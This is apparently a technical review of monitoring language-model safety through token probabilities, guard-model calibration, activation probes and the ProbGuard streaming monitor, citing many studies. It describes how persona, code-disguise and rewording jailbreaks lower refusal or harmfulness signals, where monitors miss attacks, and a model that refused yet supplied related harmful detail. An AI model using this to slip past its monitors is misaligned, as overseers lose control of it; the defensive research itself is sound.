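There is some evidence that models compute harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests clustered together, whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the end of the template, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so those for harmful requests it would answer resembled those for harmless requests it would answer.

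The refusal score comes from the end of the template, where the activations mostly reflect the coming behaviour.

Clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They computed the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, called it the harmfulness direction, and added it to the activations of harmless requests. They built a refusal direction in a similar way. Then they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", even though it makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

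A reader of the forum post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that the experiment counted "No" as a refusal token, even though answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely, and that whether models have any deeper concept of declining was an open question. This is a problem for a monitor that reads refusal words, because those words can become likely without any change in how the model would classify the request.

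*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly unrelated by layer 27. The paper also examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Prompts that disguised the request as code lowered both signals. Reworded requests lowered the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and the model still answered.

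The harmfulness signal returned once the model started writing. At the point in the reply where the signals peaked for each kind of attack, it was strong for the persona and rewording attacks and moderate for the code attack. A monitor that also checks tokens after the first may therefore find evidence that was missing at the start. However, Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, AdvBench and UltraChat, so some of what they call harmfulness may be a difference in writing style.

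Training models so that the two signals rise together cut the average success rate of attacks to less than a quarter of its original level on both main models, without increasing over-refusal. This training might also make the refusal probability a better measure of harm, but that would need testing.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* gives the clearest demonstration that refusal can change while the subject stays the same. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous questions that the model refused in at least six out of ten tries when they were open-ended. With four answer options attached, the model gave "I", its usual first word for a refusal, a probability below 0.01. For the questions it got right, the correct letter's probability averaged about 0.77. When the researchers switched off ten of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing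 a letter, the probability of "I" rose to about 0.05. The answer format was therefore suppressing refusal, although switching off these heads restored only a little of it.

The multiple-choice reply may be less dangerous, since a single letter reveals less than a written explanation. But both versions of the request are about the same hazardous topic, and a monitor that relied on the refusal score would flag only one of them.

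### When the first token and the full reply disagree

First-token probabilities do not always predict even what a model will write. In the early 2020s, researchers often graded multiple-choice tests by comparing the first-token probabilities of the answer letters, which is essentially how a label-token score works. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices this method produced with the answers six chat models wrote. On 414 opinion-survey questions, the two disagreed 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13% of the time for Llama 2 70B.

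Refusals caused many of the mismatches. Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half of the questions, but the calculation always produces an option. Telling the models to start their answers with a single letter reduced the problem for most of them but didn't eliminate it. These are old models and the larger ones did better, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Wang and colleagues found that when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction without the example. The model's written answers were much more evenly spread. An operator who includes a worked example ending in "unsafe" could raise all the label-token scores in the same way.

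Some researchers still use the first token to identify refusals because full replies take long to generate. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) searched for the smallest changes in activations that would turn a successful jailbreak back into a refusal. They counted a reply as a refusal if its first token matched the first token of the model's reply to the original, undisguised request.

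Judging replies by their first word was good enough for comparing methods. The paper supports this shortcut with pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak version. The two replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma 2 2B (5.5%). When a grader checked the full replies in 50 Llama cases, the paper's method still outperformed the two it was compared with.

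In one failure, the reply opened with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then gave a second answer that complied. In another, the prompt asked for a numbered series of texts, so the reply started with "I" as a Roman numeral. A monitor that counts "I" as a refusal word would give both openings a high refusal score.

Kumar and Ahuja accept the limitation partly because the failures are concentrated in a few jailbreak methods, so researchers can anticipate them. This is reasonable for an experiment with a fixed set of prompts. In live use, however, an attacker who finds one of those methods can use it every time, and the failure rate on that attacker's traffic could be far above 10%.

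A reply can also begin with a sincere refusal and still cause concern. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without a system prompt and graded 5.3% of the replies as harmful. Anthropic describes a pattern in which the model declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one case, it would not name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and many of these replies discouraged drug use. A first-token refusal score would probably have counted them as safe refusals, whether or not they were harmful.

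The opposite error also happens. In tests by Park and colleagues, some failed jailbreaks looked like compliance before the model wrote its first word.

### ProbGuard: predicting the unsafe reply directly

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use token probabilities to predict the event that matters most for stopping a reply. Their monitor estimates the chance that a reply will turn out unsafe, given the request $x$ and the state $S_k$ of the reply after $k$ tokens:

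$$C_k = P(\text{finished reply is unsafe} \mid x, S_k)$$

Nobody can observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by sampling. The served model continues the same opening 16 times at a temperature of 1, for up to 512 tokens each time. A judge model called CalibEval then marks each result $R^{(n)}$ as unsafe (1) or safe (0), and the average becomes the training target:

$$\tilde{C}_k = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{n=1}^{16} J\big(R^{(n)}\big)$$

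If four of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.25. Using 16 continuations is a compromise between accuracy and compute. The safe-or-unsafe decision differed from the one based on 128 continuations in 3.6% of cases with 16 continuations and in 5.6% with eight.

ProbGuard is itself a language model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. An ordinary guard model reads the tokens that the served model chose. ProbGuard reads a blend of the tokens that it might have chosen. For each position, the system takes the 50 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. It then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside ProbGuard, and computes the weighted average:

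$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar{p}_{ij}\,\mathbf{e}_{ij}$$

$\bar{p}_{ij}$ is the rescaled probability of candidate $j$ at position $i$, and $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ is its embedding. If the only candidates were "Sorry" at 0.6 and "Sure" at 0.4, the input would be 60% of the embedding for "Sorry" plus 40% of the embedding for "Sure". Tokenizers differ between models, so the system first turns each candidate back into text, splits it with ProbGuard's own tokenizer, and averages the embeddings of the pieces. This lets one monitor work with several served models.

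Given the request and these blended inputs, ProbGuard outputs a predicted risk $\hat{C}$. Training minimizes the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\tilde{C}\ln\hat{C} + (1-\tilde{C})\ln(1-\hat{C})\big]$$

For a target of 0.25, the loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the prediction is 0.25, and rises to 1.75 when the prediction is 0.9. Because the targets are fractions, training rewards a monitor for giving an intermediate score to an opening that could lead to either outcome.

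Huang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on three served models with 1,000 prompts from each of three datasets. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on prompts from the PKU dataset, after ten tokens of the reply:

| Monitor | Type | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard, 8B | Trained on the sampled targets | 0.0141 | 0.0249 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | Guard for unfinished replies | 0.1151 | 0.0979 |
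| ShieldGemma | Guard model | 0.1521 | 0.1541 |
| P(True) | Label-token score | 0.2556 | 0.2599 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 0.4007 | 0.4199 |
| Linear probe | Activation probe | 0.5483 | 0.6382 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest ECE in eight. The exception was Llama 3 8B on the S-Eval dataset, where ShieldHead, a classifier attached to the served model's activations, had an ECE of 0.0942, compared with 0.0989 for ProbGuard.

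The team also used the monitor to stop replies to six kinds of jailbreak after ten tokens. With no defence, the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 53.8% of the time on prompts from AdvBench and 37.8% on prompts from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. With the 8-billion-parameter ProbGuard, the success rates fell to 0.83% and 0.67%. Llama Guard 3 was the best of the other monitors overall, at 3.67% and 1.17%. Each average covers 600 attempts, so in total 9 attacks succeeded against ProbGuard and 29 against Llama Guard 3.

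### How much of this comes from the token probabilities?

ProbGuard's rivals scored very poorly in the calibration table, but most of them were built for a different task. The test required guard models to predict how a reply would end from its first ten tokens, which ProbGuard was trained to do and they were not. A monitor that always answered 0.5 would have a Brier score of at most 0.25 on this test, because no target is more than 0.5 away. Eight of the 13 rivals did worse than that on Qwen3-8B and PKU. This suggests a mismatch between their scores and the task, and is only weak evidence of how well calibrated guard models are on finished text.

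The Brier scores are also not comparable with those from most other studies. Huang and colleagues measure the distance between the prediction and the estimated risk, whereas the usual Brier score compares the prediction with what actually happened. If the true risk is 0.25 and the monitor predicts 0.25, it scores 0 by their measure but 0.19 on average by the usual one.

A comparison of different inputs, all trained on the same targets, gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from.

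| Input, on PKU | Qwen3-8B Brier / ECE | Llama 3 8B Brier / ECE | Gemma 2 9B Brier / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of likely tokens | 0.0141 / 0.0249 | 0.0227 / 0.0275 | 0.0043 / 0.0070 |
| Chosen tokens only | 0.0159 / 0.0179 | 0.0286 / 0.0409 | 0.0055 / 0.0058 |
| Activations | 0.0886 / 0.0290 | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |

On Qwen3-8B, the tokens the model actually chose worked almost as well as the full blend and had a lower ECE. The blend helped more on Llama 3. The activation version had a Brier score of 0.089, compared with 0.548 for the ordinary linear probe in the main comparison. The two may differ in other ways, but most of the gain seems to come from training on sampled outcomes. The probabilities add a smaller improvement.

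Much of ProbGuard's performance may also come from the request itself, which it receives in full. The comparison has no version that receives only the request. Waiting for 20 tokens of the reply instead of five improved the 8-billion-parameter version's Brier score only slightly, from 0.0174 to 0.0157.

The judge model, CalibEval, produced both the training targets and the targets for the calibration test. If it consistently misjudges some kind of reply, ProbGuard can learn the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct. CalibEval agreed with the PKU dataset's labels 94% of the time and flagged 5.8% of the replies labelled safe. GPT-5 flagged 41% of those replies, so what counts as unsafe depends heavily on the choice of judge.

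Unsafe replies are hard to predict in general because judges disagree about which replies are unsafe. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the refusal rates that two judges measured had a correlation of 0.99 across models and test sets, but their rates of harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.36. One judge found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of the toxic prompts in one test, and the other found 1.12%. Refusals are much easier to label, which is part of the refusal score's appeal, but that doesn't make refusal the right event to predict. The ProbGuard jailbreak results are more convincing evidence about harm, because GPT-5 judged those replies.

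The main gap in the evidence is how often ProbGuard would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic. All 3,000 training prompts were harmful, and so were the prompts in the jailbreak test, where a monitor that stopped every reply would have reduced attack success to zero. Huang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on held-out PKU data, using a measure that penalizes false alarms on that data, but they report no false positive rate for everyday requests and no AUROC. Anyone considering ProbGuard would need to test it on normal conversations, especially harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in OR-Bench.

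For Gemma 2 9B on PKU, Qwen3Guard-stream had a Brier score of only 0.0101, not far from ProbGuard's 0.0043. Gemma probably gives very few unsafe replies to these prompts. If so, a monitor that always predicted zero risk would also do well, but the paper doesn't include that baseline.

ProbGuard doesn't need activations, but it takes more computation than a refusal score, which needs very little. The 8-billion-parameter version is about as large as the models it monitored and took 36.4 seconds to score 1,000 cases on the team's hardware. The smallest version took 12.8 seconds, used 3.3 GB of memory, and missed 2.8% of the attacks. Both versions use the 50 most likely tokens at each position, so a customer whose provider returns only 20 would have to use a shorter list and check whether the scores are still reliable.

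## Are the probabilities on safety labels calibrated?

A label-token score comes from a direct question about safety, so it should track harm better than a refusal score. But an operator can read 0.8 as an 80% chance of harm only if the score is calibrated. The best-known evidence that it might be is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. For the largest models, answers were correct about as often as the probabilities of their letters implied.

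Each model then checked its own work. It answered a question, then received a second prompt containing its answer and had to say whether the answer was true or false. The probability it assigned to "true", called P(True), was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration, not AUROC.

P(True) is a label-token score for a different question, and Huang and colleagues used a version of it as a baseline for ProbGuard. But the good calibration reported in 2022 may not carry over to safety labels. Wording mattered even for factual questions, where replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. What counts as "unsafe" also depends on whose policy the labels follow, so it lacks the settled answer that a factual question has.

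### How later training sharpens probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested models straight after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining favours accurate probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the texts of some kind are unsafe, and that the model gives "unsafe" a probability of $p$ for all of them. The average pretraining loss has the same form as ProbGuard's, so it is lowest at $p = 0.7$. In reinforcement learning, the model instead gets a reward for each right answer. If a right label earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is:

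$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the label is wrong 30% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated, and that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests.

Guard models usually learn from labelled examples, but they can become overconfident too. Each training text has one label, so the target is always 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches it. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105, compared with 0.010 at 0.99. Long training on the same examples therefore rewards extreme scores, even for texts that human reviewers would disagree about.

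Recent models still give extreme probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a model choose the better of two replies, A or B, and read the probabilities of the two letters. Most of these probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. In the group with the highest probabilities of A, the average was 0.98, but A was the better reply only 61% of the time. The experiment didn't test the model as it was before its later training, so it can't show how much that training contributed to the overconfidence.

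### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues published the broadest test of guard models in October 2024. They ran nine open guards on twelve public datasets and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of the rescaled label probabilities. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified.

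When most scores are above 0.9, an operator has to choose thresholds between values like 0.990 and 0.999. Rounding the scores to two decimals would make many of them identical. Storing the log-odds avoids this.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation prompts and 68.1% on HarmBench prompts, while WildGuard's was 33.8% on the moderation prompts and 6.3% on HarmBench. However, a low ECE on a one-sided dataset is weak evidence of calibration. HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so a guard that answers "unsafe" to everything with high confidence gets a low ECE there.

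Jailbreaks made calibration worse, particularly for prompts. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe cases flagged). This F1 score means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures use the same labels, most of the ECE must come from underconfidence, because WildGuard was usually right about these prompts but gave its verdicts middling probabilities. Correcting for overconfidence on ordinary traffic would therefore have made calibration on these attacks worse.

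Calibration also depended on which model wrote the reply. Liu and colleagues split the adversarial replies into ten groups by source model and scored each group separately.

| Guard | Lowest ECE (model that wrote the replies) | Highest ECE (model that wrote the replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |
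| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |

Some of this spread is probably noise, because splitting the data leaves fewer replies in each group. But the gaps are large enough that an operator who changes the served model should remeasure the guard's calibration. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from only one model generalize less well to replies from other models.

They also looked for causes by testing the guards on nearly empty inputs. Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was a single space, but only 18.2% when it was the single word "unsafe", which asks for nothing harmful. In another test, they replaced the reply with a space and asked Llama Guard 3 to judge the reply. Its judgment still depended partly on the prompt, as the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one.

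### Are newer guards better?

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested more recent guards on seven datasets that they had not used for training. These are some of the ECE results:

| Guard | Replies in BeaverTails | OpenAI moderation prompts | Harmless prompts in PHTest | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 27.1% | 15.5% | 7.0% | 12.7% |
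| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 12.7% | 16.5% | 29.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 12.7% | 20.6% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 14.2% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 8.8% |

Newer guards are not consistently better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 did worse on average than Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard ranked texts best of all the guards but had a higher average ECE than most guards of its size. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, and this probably added to its errors on harmless prompts.

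The two Llama Guards were well calibrated on PHTest prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, and poorly calibrated on BeaverTails. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian were poorly calibrated on PHTest and well calibrated on BeaverTails. The Llama Guards lean towards "safe" and the others towards "unsafe", so their scores are biased as well as too extreme. The datasets also use different thresholds for "unsafe", so no single correction can fit all of them.

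Newer guards can still confuse the prompt with the reply. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, in 250 pairs. Qwen3Guard labeled the reply "unsafe" 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe. ShieldGemma's rate didn't change, and NemoGuard's rose by 0.4 points. The latter two have separate templates for judging prompts and replies, which seems to be an easy way to avoid the problem.

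LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, had the lowest average ECE. It hides some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once with the label "safe" in view and once with "unsafe". The score is the difference in how well the two labels explain the text $x$:

$$s = \ln P(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln P(x \mid \text{safe}), \qquad P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The second formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is rarely true of live traffic. By default the guard repeats this with three random sets of hidden words, so each text takes six passes. Lek and colleagues also had the same model give an ordinary one-word verdict, which ranked texts less well. They don't report the verdict's calibration, so it's unclear how much the new scoring method improved calibration.

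*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained existing guards to be less sensitive to changes in wording that preserve the meaning. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35–40%, but the better version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 23%.

There is less evidence on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In their ProbGuard comparison, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.35 for GPT-Safeguard, which is apparently the same model. However, the guards in that test had to predict the outcome from the first ten tokens of a reply.

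### Correcting the scores without retraining

Temperature scaling divides both label logits by a constant $T$, which the operator chooses by minimizing the loss on labelled examples. For two labels, it changes the score $s$ to:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}}-z_{\text{safe}})/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score by $T$. A score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.9, so at $T = 2$ it becomes 0.88. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Landesberg proves more generally that no strictly increasing function of a score can change which case ranks highest. Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a guard that is biased towards one label.

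Contextual calibration tries to remove such a lean without using labelled examples. The operator gives the guard an input with no content. *UniGuard* (2026), which applies the method to current guards, lists "N/A", an empty string and a single space as options. If the guard gives this input a score of $s_0$, the operator divides each label's probability by the probability it had on the empty input, and rescales:

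$$s' = \frac{s/s_0}{s/s_0 + (1-s)/(1-s_0)}$$

This subtracts the log-odds of $s_0$ from the log-odds of every score. The ranking stays the same here too, but the verdicts can change.

Liu and colleagues tried both methods on all nine guards. They chose the temperature on XSTest, a small dataset, and used it everywhere. They used a space as the empty input. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

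| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Replies: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
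| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine guards on replies, though never by more than about three points. Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards on prompts, also by small amounts, and made most guards worse on replies.

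Contextual calibration can go wrong, as it did with WildGuard. The model gave a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so $s_0$ was 0.005. That confidence isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because a space is harmless. But the correction raises a score of 0.05 to 0.91, so the guard now flags a text it was fairly sure was safe. WildGuard's ECE fell to almost zero on the two sets of purely harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation prompts.

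The researchers also tried batch calibration, which estimates the model's bias from the average score over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. This fails when the batch is one-sided. If every prompt is harmful, the high average is correct, but the method treats it as bias. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of harmful prompts, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%.

These corrections would probably work better with labelled examples from the traffic the guard will score. With those examples, the operator can also fit Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one constant, as temperature scaling does, and adds a second constant that can remove a bias towards one label. The ranking doesn't change as long as the first constant is positive.

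### When the model reasons before its verdict

Many newer judges and guards write out their reasoning before they give a label. The label's probability then depends on that reasoning, and if the reasoning ends "so this request is clearly harmful", there is little doubt about the next word. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient, and had to fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field.

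Across 279 verdicts, the median probability of the chosen label was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the dataset's label was "conflicting" but the model chose "supports" or "refutes", "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict token only records a decision the model already made in its reasoning.

Xu also tried to get an immediate verdict by limiting the answer to one letter. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were then punctuation and text fragments. The other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which means probabilities of less than one in ten billion.

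A model can give a near-certain label even when it has information pointing the other way. Xu gave some of the same claims to GPT-5.6 Terra in a new conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. The model's answer was yes, with quotations from each side, for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had earlier given a one-sided verdict. For gpt-oss-120b, this test failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so it's unknown whether that model also detected the conflicts.

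Safety guards have the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons about text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Temperature scaling can't help because it can't separate tied scores.

Na's own guard gives a score without reasoning and had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Its score was also far more useful for deciding which cases to refer elsewhere. When the operator referred the least certain half, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. However, this guard uses a small trained classifier on top of a language model, so its calibration is weak evidence of how well calibrated ordinary label tokens are.

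**Repeated sampling.** One way to get a usable score from a reasoning guard is to run it several times and count the "unsafe" verdicts. This estimates the probability of the label averaged over all the reasoning $c$ that the guard might write:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, c)$$

But Na found that two runs of the reasoning guard on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time, or 7.8% with images. Two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of an "unsafe" verdict. The rate would be 2.5% if the guard were equally likely to give either verdict on 5% of texts and always gave the same verdict on the rest. Averaging repeated verdicts would then still give nearly every text a score of 0 or 1. The guard probably makes most of its mistakes consistently, and repeated sampling can't reveal those. Repeated sampling is also slow, since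 each verdict took about ten seconds on Na's hardware.

Another option is to read the label's probability before the guard starts to reason. In an earlier study of text-only guards, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na found that reasoning changed the first verdict on only about 5% of inputs but took roughly 100 times as much compute.

This works only if the model is ready to give a label. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five small open models which of two responses was better and told them to answer with one character. On one benchmark, three Qwen3 models started to write an explanation instead for 12% to 49% of the pairs. Software can still compare the logits of the two labels in these cases, but the result depended very little on the responses themselves. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the comparison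 favored the same position 90% of the time, nearly always the first.

The forced comparison could favour a default label in the same way on a yes-or-no safety question, although there are no two responses to swap. The operator can catch this by checking whether the most likely token in the whole vocabulary is a label. Villuri and colleagues let the model write a full answer only when the top token wasn't a label, which avoided 85.5% of full answers. Even when a model started with a label, its final answer contradicted that label in up to 5.5% of cases.

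The check has to be repeated for each model, task and choice of labels. Qwen3 8B answered directly on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. Some reasoning models can't answer directly. *SLMJury* (2026) limited judges to ten tokens, and models that always think first used all ten before reaching a verdict.

An operator should also decide whether the monitor sees the served model's reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers to factual questions, 23.2% of which were correct. Qwen3 8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. A threshold chosen for a monitor that sees only the answers may therefore be wrong for one that also sees the reasoning.

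### Asking the model for a number

An operator can read the token probabilities or ask the model to write down a probability. Landesberg compared the two methods on 490 pairs of replies. The table sorts the pairs into five groups by the probability that reply A was better.

| Range | Stated: average | Stated: A was better | Token: average | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
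| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap over the five groups was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages count each group equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains. Weighting the groups by size would still show the token probabilities to be poorly calibrated, because most of them fall in the two outer groups, where the gaps are 0.29 and 0.37. Landesberg attributes the difference to the model becoming very confident when it has to answer with just a letter, while asking for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty.

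However, the comparison used raw token probabilities, which the operator could correct. A temperature of 6 would turn 0.98 into 0.66 and 0.03 into 0.36, each within about 0.05 of the observed share. The operator would need some labelled pairs to make this correction, and it wouldn't fix the ranking, which was poor because A won more often in the group around 0.31 than in the group around 0.69. The comparison also used judgements of which reply was better, and people disagree about that more than about an obviously dangerous request.

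Stated numbers are coarse because models reuse a few round values. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 rated replies from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and two replies to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. With so many ties, a monitor can't be set to flag exactly the riskiest 1% of requests. Token probabilities are continuous, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses them instead of bare verdicts as its main baseline for methods that see only a model's output. The paper notes that a sampled yes or no discards most of the ranking information.

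Stated confidence that is well calibrated on easy cases can also be misleading. In Xu's study, a panel of three models gave verdicts with confidence scores, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.07 on 100 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted. When the evidence conflicted and the panel wrongly judged a claim supported or refuted, its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 for correct verdicts on the clear claims. No confidence threshold could remove these errors without also removing many correct verdicts.

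These studies don't show whether token probabilities or stated probabilities are better for safety labels. An operator who has labelled traffic can fit a correction to the token probabilities and compare the corrected values with stated probabilities on the same cases. For an operator without labels, Landesberg's results support asking the model to state a probability, if the longer answer is acceptable.

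### Judges trained to give calibrated probabilities

Developers can also train a judge to give better probabilities in the first place. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), at the company FuturixAI, trained a judge to assess whether answers to maths problems are correct. They added a trained output layer to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model so that it gives a probability for each option without writing any text. The system runs each question with the options in both orders, averages the results and applies Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labelled answers.

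The comparison judge used the same Qwen model, prompt and corrections, but read the ordinary probabilities of the option letters. Both judges scored answers from a small model while it was being trained. The trained judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary token probabilities. The token probabilities were still poorly calibrated after Platt scaling, probably in part because the labelled answers came from other models.

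The trained judge became overconfident on the hardest problems. It gave answers an average score of 0.28, but only 17% were right. A safety monitor could have the same problem with ambiguous requests, where its operator most needs a good estimate.

Agnihotri and Kapoor report expected calibration error (ECE), but to choose between methods they rely on the Brier score and a similar measure, the log loss, which also reward a judge for telling cases apart. After calibration, a judge that gives every case the same score, equal to the overall share of correct answers, has an ECE of zero. Similarly, if 1% of requests were harmful, a safety monitor could achieve an ECE of zero by giving every request a score of 0.01, but it would be useless for deciding which requests to escalate.

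## How does the signal compare with separate classifiers and activation probes?

An activation probe trained on examples that resemble the live traffic usually ranks risky cases better than a label-token score, and it takes almost no compute to run. When the traffic differs from those examples, a label-token score from a large model often does better than the probe. The refusal score takes the least work to set up, but it repeats the served model's mistakes about what to refuse.

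| | Refusal score | Label-token score from the served model | Separate classifier or guard model | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Log-probabilities of the reply | Log-probabilities of the answer to a safety question | The text, plus the classifier's own scores | Internal activations |
| Labelled data | Only to set a threshold | Only to set a threshold and correct the scores | None if ready-made, thousands of examples if not | Tens to thousands of examples for each served model |
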